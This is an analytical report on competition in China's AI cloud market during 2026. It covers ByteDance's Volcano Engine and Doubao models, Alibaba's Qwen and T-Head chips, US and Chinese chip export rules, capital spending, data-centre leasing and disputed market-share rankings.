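By late 2026, ByteDance's flagship model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, and Alibaba's, Qwen4-Max, were both closed. ByteDance has largely kept its best models closed, but Alibaba built much of Qwen's popularity on models that anyone can download. Gordon noted in April that Alibaba had released some recent models in closed form, at least at first. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Buyers can use either flagship only as a service, and those who want open weights from Alibaba have to choose an older or smaller Qwen model.

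The main argument for a closed flagship is quality. Doubao 2.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in several tests of coding and agent work, according to Huanqiu's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026). In one trial it worked on a chip design for almost 18 hours, went through nine rounds of revision and completed the simulation and testing. A chip company might pay a lot for that. But a shop's refund agent needs to find an order and apply a short policy, which a much weaker model may do equally well. The shop can check by running a few hundred old cases through both models.

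Open weights give the buyer more control. A company that has downloaded a Qwen model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, which is useful once it has tested a workflow with it. ByteDance partly meets this need by offering a fixed version of Doubao 2.1 alongside Seed Evolving, a series it updates every week or two. Tan says the fixed version is for companies that don't want unexpected changes, even good ones. But ByteDance still decides how long to keep the fixed version available.

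Customers can fine-tune models on Volcano Ark, which means training them further on their own examples. The white paper describes the fine-tuned model as the shared property of the model's provider and the company that supplied the training data. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight Qwen model can generally move the fine-tuned model to another cloud or to its own machines.

Privacy used to be the strongest reason to run a model in-house. Volcano Engine now offers confidential inference, which processes prompts in an isolated part of the hardware that its own staff can't read. It also gives customers a technical report they can use to verify the set-up. This will satisfy some companies, but not those whose rules forbid sending the data outside at all.

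In China, using a closed model also saves a company some regulatory work. Volcano Engine has already filed Doubao with the authorities and controls what the model generates. A company that runs its own model on rented servers has to check that the model has the necessary filings and set up its own content controls if it serves the public. A company that uses Doubao may still need to file its own public service.

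Open-weight models are free to download but can be expensive to run. A suitable machine that costs 90 yuan an hour and runs all year would cost about 788,000 yuan, compared with 82,000 yuan for the refund agent's tokens on Doubao 2.1 Pro. To break even, the shop would need to process about 9,600 refunds a day, assuming one machine could handle that many. It would need about 77,000 a day if the alternative were one of the small models that ByteDance and Alibaba sell for about 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Running a model in-house saves money mainly for companies with very heavy use or with machines that would otherwise sit idle.

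A company can also rent an open-weight model from a cloud provider. It pays by the token and doesn't have to manage machines, but it can still switch to another provider that sells the same model or run the model in-house later. Volcano Ark also offers other companies' models, so a company could rent an open-weight model without leaving ByteDance's platform.

Open weights make the model easier to move, but the rest of the agent is harder to move. Customers have some ways around this. ByteDance released the core of Coze, its other platform for building agents, as open-source software in 2025, according to zhangxinyue (2025), so customers can run that part themselves. Alibaba's data-analysis tool, Quick BI, can connect to agents built on HiAgent, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Agent management*, so a company can use the two suppliers together.

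An agent's memory is the hardest part to move to another platform. Zhang expects customers to stay with their agents because the agents accumulate knowledge and improve with use. "If that data isn't portable, migrating platforms becomes impractical," Zhang told TMTPost. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask how to export an agent's memory before the agent has accumulated two years of it.

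## Where does the computing power come from?

ByteDance runs most of its computing in rented data centres in China, using both Nvidia and Chinese chips, and it rents more Nvidia chips abroad. The first reports put its 2026 budget at 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), and by late May it was discussing as much as $70 billion. But Washington and Beijing both restrict which chips it can use.

### A growing budget

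In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. About 85 billion yuan of that was for AI processors. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarising the article, noted that the biggest American technology companies had together spent more than $300 billion on data centres in 2025.

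Caixin Global described the same 160 billion yuan as a broader AI budget that included 5 billion for recruiting specialists and funding research. Salaries aren't normally capital expenditure, so the equipment budget may have been slightly less than 160 billion yuan.

The 85 billion yuan for processors was more than eight times what IDC estimates Volcano Engine earned from AI cloud services in 2025. ByteDance must therefore have wanted most of the chips for its own apps and research, or for customers it hoped to win later.

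By May 2026, ByteDance's planned capital spending for the year had grown to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, as Feng reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). One of Feng's sources gave rising memory prices as a reason, so some of the increase bought no extra computing power. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion, according to Backlist's *ByteDance reportedly discussing up to $70B in 2026 AI capex* (2026). That is the latest public figure, but 200 billion yuan is the safer number because the $70 billion was the upper end of a plan still under discussion.

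ByteDance can pay for much of this itself. Its net profit was $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Bloomberg put its profit for 2025 at $50 billion. (The fall of more than 70% that CnTechPost reported for 2025 must use another definition of profit. Otherwise ByteDance would have made over $165 billion in 2024, which is implausible for a company with quarterly revenue of about $50 billion.)

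A profit of $40 billion a year would fall about $30 billion short of a $70 billion budget. In September, ByteDance was preparing to borrow $29.6 billion from a group of banks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The loan could have other purposes, so the similarity between the two amounts may be a coincidence.

### Who gets the chips?

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter of 2026, but the company is aiming for only 30% to 45% growth next year, partly because new export rules have made its supply of computing power uncertain (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026).

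ByteDance also has to divide its chips between training models, running its own apps and serving Volcano Engine's customers. Training ties up large groups of connected chips for long periods, and preparing the training data takes additional computing power. Seed, ByteDance's research team, estimates that producing 100 trillion usable tokens of artificial training data could mean generating about 1,000 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). All Doubao users together used that many tokens in five or six days in June, but much of ordinary use consists of prompts, which take less computing power to process than the same number of tokens takes to generate.

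The consumer apps need more chips every month. The Doubao chatbot had 227 million monthly users in December 2025 and 345 million by September 2026, a rise of about half. Free users bring in no direct revenue, but ByteDance can hardly make them wait while it serves paying customers such as carmakers. In the first half of 2025, outside customers accounted for less than a tenth of Doubao's daily tokens. ByteDance doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its own use and outside customers, and the token figure leaves out chips that Volcano Engine rents out directly.

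The clearest sign of a shortage is the ten-hour wait for Seedance 2.0 videos. Volcano Engine rationed its chips at the time, giving priority to companies that had committed money in advance. But the queue was for one unusually popular video model, so it doesn't show that customers using Doubao to process text also had to wait.

Tencent chose to put its own needs first. ByteDance has more reason to keep some chips for outside customers, since its chief executive now describes selling access to models as a basic business. But it also needs chips for research. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, cited its lack of computing resources when leaving for ByteDance in 2024, according to Caixin Global. If Volcano Engine's customers used too many chips, ByteDance could lose researchers for the same reason.

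### Two governments' permission

ByteDance was Nvidia's largest Chinese customer in 2024. A Caixin Global caption ranks it second only to Microsoft among buyers of Nvidia chips, without giving a year. Most recently, ByteDance has wanted the H200 for China. That chip is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still good for training.

Buying an H200 requires approval from both the US and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) began judging export licence applications for chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen for unauthorised remote users, so Volcano Engine would have to check who was renting its H200s.

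Beijing then held up the purchases, partly to protect China's own chipmakers, and had still not approved any imports in May. In July officials told ByteDance, Alibaba and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total for all companies might be under 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to temporarily relieve a shortage of training chips and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

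The first chips arrived that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. No larger delivery seems to have become public by early December.

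### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

ByteDance can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. Both ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models at data centres in Singapore and Malaysia where non-Chinese operators own the chips, according to a *Financial Times* report that TechSpot summarised. One of these operators, Aolani Cloud of Singapore, planned to spend more than $2.5 billion on hardware in Malaysia for ByteDance, AInauten wrote, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. On 1 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale, a British company, had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes this figure to unnamed sources.

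These chips can help Volcano Engine even if its Chinese customers never use them, because when Seed trains a model in Malaysia, more chips in China are free to process customers' requests.

The United States has been making this harder. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one based outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). ByteDance therefore couldn't avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still rent them from a foreign owner.

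A rule that took effect on 19 November also covers renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

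The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is

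1,980 × 8 = about 15,800.

A customer would reach the limit with about 760 H200s, or with fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. That is a tiny number for ByteDance. By comparison, Tencent was due to get 6,000 of the newer GB300s from Nscale in Indonesia.

Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ByteDance uses data centres, or plans to expand, in all of these countries except Indonesia, according to 鞭牛士Bianews's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026).

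ByteDance could benefit more than most Chinese companies from an exemption to the licence requirement for data centres. The exemption covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos TikTok shows, although operators must report it. A group of chips that also trained Doubao wouldn't qualify.

China has threatened countermeasures. The effect on ByteDance will depend on how many licences BIS grants. If BIS refuses most of them, ByteDance will have to move more of its training back to China, where Seed and Volcano Engine's customers would compete for the same chips.

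### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs

ByteDance has been spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips. It relies on Huawei's Ascend chips for training and Cambricon's for some of the more demanding inference, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips*. Chips from Iluvatar CoreX would handle inference for large numbers of online users. ByteDance was planning to buy at least 50,000 of them, Chen reported in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (2026).

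Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips because a provider can spread separate requests across many machines, while large-scale training depends on thousands of chips working together. But ByteDance has made progress with training too. In early December 2026, Yicai Global reported that ByteDance had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The report makes it more plausible that ByteDance could train its best models without Nvidia, but doesn't show that it could, because the flagship that companies pay for is a different model, Doubao 2.1 Pro. ByteDance says it will use the experience for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese processors.

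Chinese chips are in short supply as well. Each one needs a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the machine, and ByteDance is competing for substrates with Huawei and others. Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That is more than its original 2026 budget for all AI processors, although a substrate normally costs much less than the chip it supports. Either ByteDance is planning a very large expansion or the figure covers more than substrates.

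ByteDance is also designing its own processors. Its next CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software, is due in early 2027, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). AI agents need CPUs as well as AI chips, because tasks such as looking up an order in a database run on a CPU. ByteDance is working with the American chipmaker Qualcomm, partly to help secure production capacity at a chip factory. Getting capacity could become harder for ByteDance's more advanced designs, because the November rule gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

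### Why ByteDance rents its data centres

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), an analysis by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has just over 24 gigawatts and that ByteDance uses about a fifth of it, nearly 5 gigawatts. They tracked more than 1,000 sites, but published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15, so their estimate is far from certain. The ByteDance figure also covers everything the company runs in China, including ordinary servers for Douyin.

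ByteDance rents nearly all of this space, while Alibaba uses both its own sites and rented ones. Exceptions include a $614 million AI data centre that ByteDance is building in Datong, in northern China, according to 鞭牛士Bianews.

In a typical lease, the landlord pays for the building, power supply and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. ByteDance can therefore spend more of its capital budget on chips. Because rent is normally counted as an operating cost, comparing ByteDance's and Alibaba's capital budgets understates how much ByteDance spends on computing. Over many years, renting may cost more than owning the building, since the landlord needs to make a profit. For now, many Chinese data centres have empty space and developers compete heavily on price, so a tenant of ByteDance's size has a strong bargaining position.

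Speed probably matters more than rent. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than 12 months. Suppose a company has bought $3 billion of chips and servers for a site of that size and expects them to last five years. Every month they wait for a building wastes $50 million. Renting from several landlords lets ByteDance take whichever suitable site is ready first. (Much of the empty space is in older buildings designed for many small tenants, which helps explain why China can have empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time.)

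Leasing moves some of the risk to the landlord, who has to deal with construction delays and find a new tenant if ByteDance leaves. But a tenant usually has to pay until the lease ends, even if export controls leave it with too few chips to fill the space.

ByteDance reportedly signed a deal in 2026 for 500 megawatts of capacity from Vnet, a Chinese data-centre company. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) describes the deal as unconfirmed. The deal would add about a tenth to ByteDance's capacity in China.

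Vnet has a large campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates from satellite images that the site is at 221 megawatts and will reach 700 in 2027. Epoch AI thinks the chips there are Huawei's. Together they have about as much computing power as 123,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H200s. Epoch AI marks ByteDance's role at the site as speculative. If Epoch AI is right about that role, the campus alone gives ByteDance about 12 times as much computing power as the H200s it received in August.

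In September the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance was discussing another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab with local data-centre operators, which would more than double its capacity in China. Epoch AI's estimate for the Vnet campus works out at about $38 million per megawatt, which is so high that it must include the chips. At that rate, equipping 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, or nearly three years of spending at $70 billion a year. So the talks are probably about space that ByteDance would fill gradually, as it gets the chips.

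## How did Alibaba and the other rivals respond?

In 2026 Alibaba spent far more on computing power, relied more on its own chips and reorganised itself around selling AI. Its cloud revenue from outside customers grew faster every quarter. Alibaba had planned most of these changes before January 2026, and there is little evidence that it made them because of ByteDance. The smaller cloud companies mostly kept to decisions they had made in 2025 and lost market share.

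### Decisions made before January 2026

Tencent had already decided to keep its chips for itself, and Huawei had decided to sell its own chips directly. These decisions gave ByteDance an opening, and Cryptonomist links them to ByteDance signing up corporate customers faster.

Tencent had money for chips, but it had uses for them other than renting them out. Its capital expenditure more than doubled in the second quarter of 2025, to 19.1 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？*. Tencent can earn money from a chip by using it to improve its advertising, without having to find a customer for the chip, whereas a chip it rents out has to compete with those of other providers.

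Alibaba's 380 billion yuan investment plan dates from early 2025, according to GMT Eight's *Alibaba’s Cloud Growth Accelerates as Competitive Pressures Mount* (2025). That September, Alibaba presented Qwen3-Max, a language model with a trillion parameters, and new networks for large groups of chips. It also added tools for building and controlling agents to Bailian, its platform for selling access to models, Forrester reported.

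But by November 2025, demand for Alibaba's AI services was growing faster than the company could install servers, according to Sun (2025). Its managers told investors that month that 380 billion yuan might be "on the low side" (MarketBeat, 2025). Alibaba, the market leader, was therefore probably turning some business away while Volcano Engine was climbing to second place.

### How fast is Alibaba spending?

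Spread evenly over three years, the 380 billion yuan plan comes to about 32 billion a quarter. 饶 reported that Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the June 2026 quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. The two quarters averaged 59 billion, and the September figure was 60% higher than a year earlier.

Alibaba also spent 122 billion yuan on property and equipment in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. That brings the total to about 240 billion yuan in 18 months, or 63% of the planned 380 billion in half the planned time. These figures cover the whole group, including its supermarkets and warehouses, so some of the money went to other things. But Alibaba attributes the recent increase to AI infrastructure, and it will almost certainly pass 380 billion yuan early.

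Alibaba attributed the increase in its capital spending to higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases as well as faster expansion, so only part of the increase went towards extra computing power (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). Alibaba also bought more CPUs because it expects customers to keep adopting AI agents.

ByteDance's budget for 2026 implies a similar pace, but ByteDance can afford it more easily because its net profit was about $10 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Alibaba made about $3 billion in the September quarter, excluding investment gains and similar items. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and negative 34.5 billion in the September quarter.

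Alibaba filled part of the gap by selling shares in August, raising HK$80 billion (about $10 billion), all of it for AI. It still had 488 billion yuan in cash and similar investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网, so it isn't about to run out. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. He has also said spending on AI computing should pay for itself within three years, which would require the new machines to be in use for most of that time.

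### Chips of its own

Alibaba designs AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, which sells them under the name Zhenwu. In August 2026 Alibaba began renting out "supernodes", groups of its current chip, the M890, connected closely enough to work as one large machine. They can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba's new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion, according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

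The next chip, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and the J900 should follow in 2028. In 信報's *阿里巴巴料明年雲業務收入增30%至45%*, Wu says Alibaba is already training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head chips and running models on Chinese-made chips in Bailian.

T-Head also supplies outside customers, who used more than 60% of the computing power from its chips in the first half of 2026, 钛媒体 reported. In the June quarter Alibaba merged T-Head with its cloud unit for reporting purposes, and by November it had confidentially filed to list T-Head on the stock market, which would raise money for more chips.

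Export controls explain this programme much better than competition from ByteDance does. Wu said Alibaba's plans for 2030 had always assumed a Chinese supply chain built around T-Head (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴：国产算力进度超预期，2028年阿里云将恢复50%以上增长*). Caixin reported that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing power to come from T-Head after 2027.

Still, the chips could give Alibaba an advantage over Volcano Engine. ByteDance buys many of its Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon, whose prices include a profit, and it competes with other customers for supply. Alibaba can keep that profit and design its chips and models to suit each other. The size of the advantage depends on how many V900s T-Head can get made, and Alibaba has to get through a difficult year first.

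### Reorganising around tokens

Alibaba started 2026 with its AI work spread across several divisions. In March it announced a reorganisation called Token Hub. Managers said at the time that they expected model-as-a-service to become the cloud unit's largest product by revenue, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.

Alibaba made another change in the June quarter. Its results announcement, 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), describes two new divisions. AI Cloud and Compute Services combines the cloud unit with T-Head. AI Labs and Applications combines the model development teams with the consumer Qwen business and QwenWork, a set of AI tools for companies.

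ByteDance reorganised its own corporate sales in July. Both companies wanted the people who make models to work more closely with the people who sell them, and neither seems to have been copying the other. Wu said in March that success with agents depends on "very close integration of model with application".

Model services are still far from being the cloud unit's largest product. 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, a November 2026 column, estimates from IDC's figures that Alibaba earned about 2.7 billion yuan from model services in the first half of the year. Its revenue from all AI-related products was 21.3 billion yuan, about eight times as much. The two figures come from different sources and don't quite cover the same things, but most of Alibaba's AI revenue clearly still comes from computing power.

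Alibaba wants to sell more model access partly because model access earns a higher gross margin than rented infrastructure. In May its managers set a target of 30 billion yuan in annualised revenue from models and applications by the end of 2026, counting both model access sold on Bailian and subscriptions to AI software. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year, so Alibaba could reach the target by selling 2.5 billion yuan in December. Its revenue for the whole of 2026 would be much lower than 30 billion yuan.

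By August the annualised figure had passed 16 billion yuan, or about 1.3 billion a month. To reach 30 billion by December, sales would have to grow by nearly 90% in four months, or about 17% a month. That is fast but not implausible, given that customer demand for tokens through Alibaba's programming interface was more than ten times as high in May and June as in the previous November and December. The bigger obstacle may be getting enough chips to process them.

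### Agents for offices and shops

Software subscriptions count towards the target too, and they let Alibaba avoid some of the competition over token prices. A company that subscribes to an office assistant is less likely to compare what each supplier charges per million tokens.

QwenWork is the main product of this kind. Its Enterprise Context feature organises a company's internal documents and meeting records so that an agent can use them. In October Alibaba added a version for online merchants, which connects to their data on Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, and handles routine shop work.

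Alibaba's counterpart to the "vast data" that the *Financial Times* credited to ByteDance is the data merchants keep on Taobao, and its benefit is easier to see. An Alibaba agent working for a kettle seller can start with the shop's existing orders, reviews and refund requests, while someone would first have to connect an agent built on HiAgent to those records. The advantage is much smaller for a carmaker or a bank, whose important data isn't on Taobao.

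Some merchants told 饶 that Alibaba's AI tools distorted product images and produced text they had to rewrite before using, and that they saw little reason to keep paying. Those complaints concern tools that came before the October product. Accio, Alibaba's AI service for international traders, has done better, with 100,000 paying companies by September, double the number in the previous quarter.

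AI Labs and Applications, the Alibaba division that makes the models and applications, is losing a lot of money. In the September quarter its revenue rose 51% to 4.4 billion yuan, but it lost 10.5 billion on adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's preferred measure of operating profit (profit before interest, tax, amortisation and some other items). The loss was three times as large as a year earlier, though smaller than the June quarter's 13.9 billion. Alibaba blames higher investment and the cost of running the Qwen app, which is mostly a consumer product.

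### Prices, and a campaign against Volcano Engine

Alibaba did not start another price war. *The Economic Observer* found no marked price cuts at the company in August 2026. That autumn, Alibaba cut the price of its flagship model by only about a sixth, far less than the cuts of May 2024.

It had little reason to go further. Wu said in November that AI computing power was still in short supply worldwide and had been especially scarce in China for the past two years, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026). If a company can't supply all its customers at the current price, cutting the price would only leave more of them waiting.

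*The Economic Observer* reported the most direct sign of a response to ByteDance: a leading cloud company, which it did not name, had begun an internal campaign against Volcano Engine. This suggests that the company sees Volcano Engine as a threat. One report about an unnamed company is thin evidence, but it fits with what salespeople told 雷峰网 about steep increases in their targets for selling models.

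### Alibaba's results, and a lower forecast

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% from a year earlier to 60.97 billion yuan in the September quarter, and revenue from outside customers rose 64%, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. The table gives the first three quarters of 2026.

| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue, billion yuan | Growth in revenue from outside customers | AI-related revenue, billion yuan |
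|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 41.6 | 40% | 9.0 |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 12.4 |
| September 2026 | 61.0 | 64% | 17.9 |

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% to 60.97 billion. The figures have included T-Head since the June quarter, but the merger doesn't explain the growth. The increase implies revenue of 39.8 billion in the September 2025 quarter, which is what Alibaba reported at the time for the cloud unit alone. Equipment sales don't explain the growth either, since recurring revenue from outside customers, which excludes those sales, grew even faster, by 67%.

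Alibaba's AI-related revenue doubled between the March and September quarters, but accounted for slightly less than half of the increase in cloud revenue. The rest came from ordinary computing and from Alibaba's own divisions, which also pay to use the cloud. Customers who build agents need databases, storage and CPUs as well as models, so demand for AI probably drove some of the growth in ordinary computing. Alibaba's ordinary computing business is much larger than Volcano Engine's, so it has more to gain from this demand.

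Some of the customers are Doubao's competitors. Chinese AI start-ups such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu don't have large data centres, so they spend much of the money they raise on renting chips, 钛媒体 reported. A cloud company can therefore make money from a start-up whose model is more popular than its own. This demand could fall quickly if investors stopped funding start-ups. Alibaba says carmakers, banks, biotechnology companies and robot makers are also using its cloud more.

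The cloud division's adjusted EBITA rose 121% to 8.8 billion yuan, or 14.5% of revenue. AI Labs and Applications lost 10.5 billion yuan, so even in its best quarter Alibaba's AI business, counting both divisions, lost about 1.7 billion yuan.

Wu then told investors to expect growth to slow to between 30% and 45% in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Alibaba had previously forecast more than 50%, according to 金融界's *招商证券国际：续将阿里巴巴-W(09988)列为中国互联网行业首选股* (2026), a summary of a stockbroker's note. The main reason was the new American rule on overseas data centres, announced three days earlier. Wu also mentioned supply-chain uncertainty. Alibaba may lower the goal it had announced only in September, of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

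If Alibaba's cloud revenue grows by less than 50%, the shortfall could exceed Volcano Engine's entire AI cloud revenue for 2025, which IDC estimated at about 10 billion yuan. At the September quarter's rate, Alibaba's cloud takes in about 244 billion yuan a year. Compared with 50% growth, 30% growth would bring in 49 billion yuan less, and 45% growth would bring in 12 billion less.

Wu expects growth to return to more than 50% in 2028, when T-Head should be producing far more chips. Alibaba has kept its target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by about 2030, with a profit margin above 20%. Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank that recommends Alibaba's shares, called the new rule a delay and suggested that scarce computing power might even support prices. They may be right, but only if Alibaba's chips arrive on time and customers are willing to wait for them.

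### Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu

Tencent still sells cloud services, although it puts its own products first. Revenue from its business services rose by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, and its managers credited AI customers' demand for GPUs, CPUs and storage. Alibaba's revenue from outside cloud customers grew twice as fast that quarter. The comparison is rough because Tencent's category includes other services, but a company that keeps chips for its own products would be expected to grow more slowly.

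Baidu's GPU rental revenue rose 184% in the same quarter. That was faster than the Chinese AI cloud market, which grew 124% in the first half of the year according to Frost & Sullivan. Yet Volcano Engine overtook Baidu in Frost & Sullivan's ranking during those months. Either Baidu's other AI services grew much more slowly or its GPU rental growth didn't last into the second quarter.

Huawei has less to lose from Volcano Engine's success than the other rivals do, because it also sells Ascend chips to ByteDance. When Volcano Engine wins a cloud customer from Huawei, ByteDance may need more chips to serve that customer, and it could buy some of them from Huawei.

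Zhipu is much smaller but competes with Volcano Engine more directly. It had 10.6% of China's revenue from language models sold as a service in the first half of 2026, or about 0.53 billion yuan. 钛媒体 puts Volcano Engine's share at 10.2%, so the start-up slightly outsold ByteDance even while raising its prices, mostly because programmers preferred its models.

### Who lost business to ByteDance?

The smaller cloud companies lost share, while Alibaba's share rose, according to all three research firms. Alibaba's accounts give some support to the firms' figures, as it reported 21.3 billion yuan of AI-related revenue for the first half of 2026, fairly close to Frost & Sullivan's estimate of 24.4 billion.

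But most of the companies losing market share were still growing. By Omdia's figures, all providers other than Alibaba and Volcano Engine together earned about 11 billion yuan from AI cloud services in the first half of 2025 and 12.5 billion in the second. Their revenue grew by 14% while the market grew by 54%, so most of the new business went to Alibaba and Volcano Engine.

Alibaba and Volcano Engine also compete less in models than their advertising suggests. 钛媒体 estimates that in the first half of 2026, about 87% of Alibaba's model revenue came from language models, while about 89% of Volcano Engine's came from video and other models. Volcano Engine earned roughly 0.5 billion yuan from language models, hardly more than it earned from all its models a year earlier, so Alibaba and Zhipu must have won much of the growth in language-model revenue.

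In video, Volcano Engine's closest Chinese competitor is probably Kling, made by the short-video company Kuaishou. Kling had revenue of more than 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and its second-quarter revenue was more than triple that of a year earlier. It had nearly 50,000 corporate customers. Even in video, ByteDance seems to have grown alongside Kling rather than by taking Kling's existing sales.

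Alibaba may still have lost business it would otherwise have won. Market shares can't show how fast it would have grown without ByteDance, and some of Volcano Engine's customers would surely have rented from Alibaba instead. But Alibaba was short of servers for much of this period, so it might have had to make them wait. Its cloud division's profit margin rose from about 10% to 14.5% in a year, when it should have fallen if Volcano Engine had been forcing Alibaba to cut prices.

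That could change in 2027. If Alibaba can't get enough chips to meet demand, its customers will look elsewhere, and Volcano Engine would be an obvious choice if it had chips to spare. But ByteDance also trains models in overseas data centres and is subject to the same American rule.

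## How has Volcano Engine done since January 2026?

Volcano Engine earned about 4.8 billion yuan from selling access to AI models in the first half of 2026, roughly three times as much as in all of 2025. That put it first in China, but about nine-tenths of the money came from video and other non-language models. It ranked only third in language models, which companies use for coding, customer service and most agents.

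### Two first places from one report

On 29 October 2026, Volcano Engine announced that it ranked first in China by revenue from model services, with a 45.1% share. Alibaba Cloud soon announced that it ranked first by revenue from language models, with 46.6%. Both cited the same IDC report on the first half of the year. AIX财经 noted that in 2025 the two companies had cited different research firms to claim first place.

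Both claims were accurate. IDC valued the whole market at 10.63 billion yuan, almost ten times its size a year earlier, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026). Language models brought in 47.0% of that, video models 32.7%, and other types, such as image and speech models, 20.2%. Alibaba had 25.2% of the whole market, and Volcano Engine had 10.2% of the language-model part.

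IDC didn't publish each company's revenue by type of model, but these percentages are enough to estimate it. For Volcano Engine:

- All models: 10.63 × 45.1% = 4.79 billion yuan
- Language models: 10.63 × 47.0% × 10.2% = 0.51 billion yuan
- Everything else: 4.79 − 0.51 = 4.28 billion yuan, or 89% of its total

The same method gives the estimates for Alibaba.

| Type of model | Whole market, billion yuan | Volcano Engine | Alibaba |
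|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5.00 | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Video, images, speech and other | 5.63 | 4.28 | 0.35 |
| All | 10.63 | 4.79 | 2.68 |

Volcano Engine had about three-quarters of the non-language market and Alibaba about 6%. 钛媒体 noted that each company led a segment where the other had little presence.

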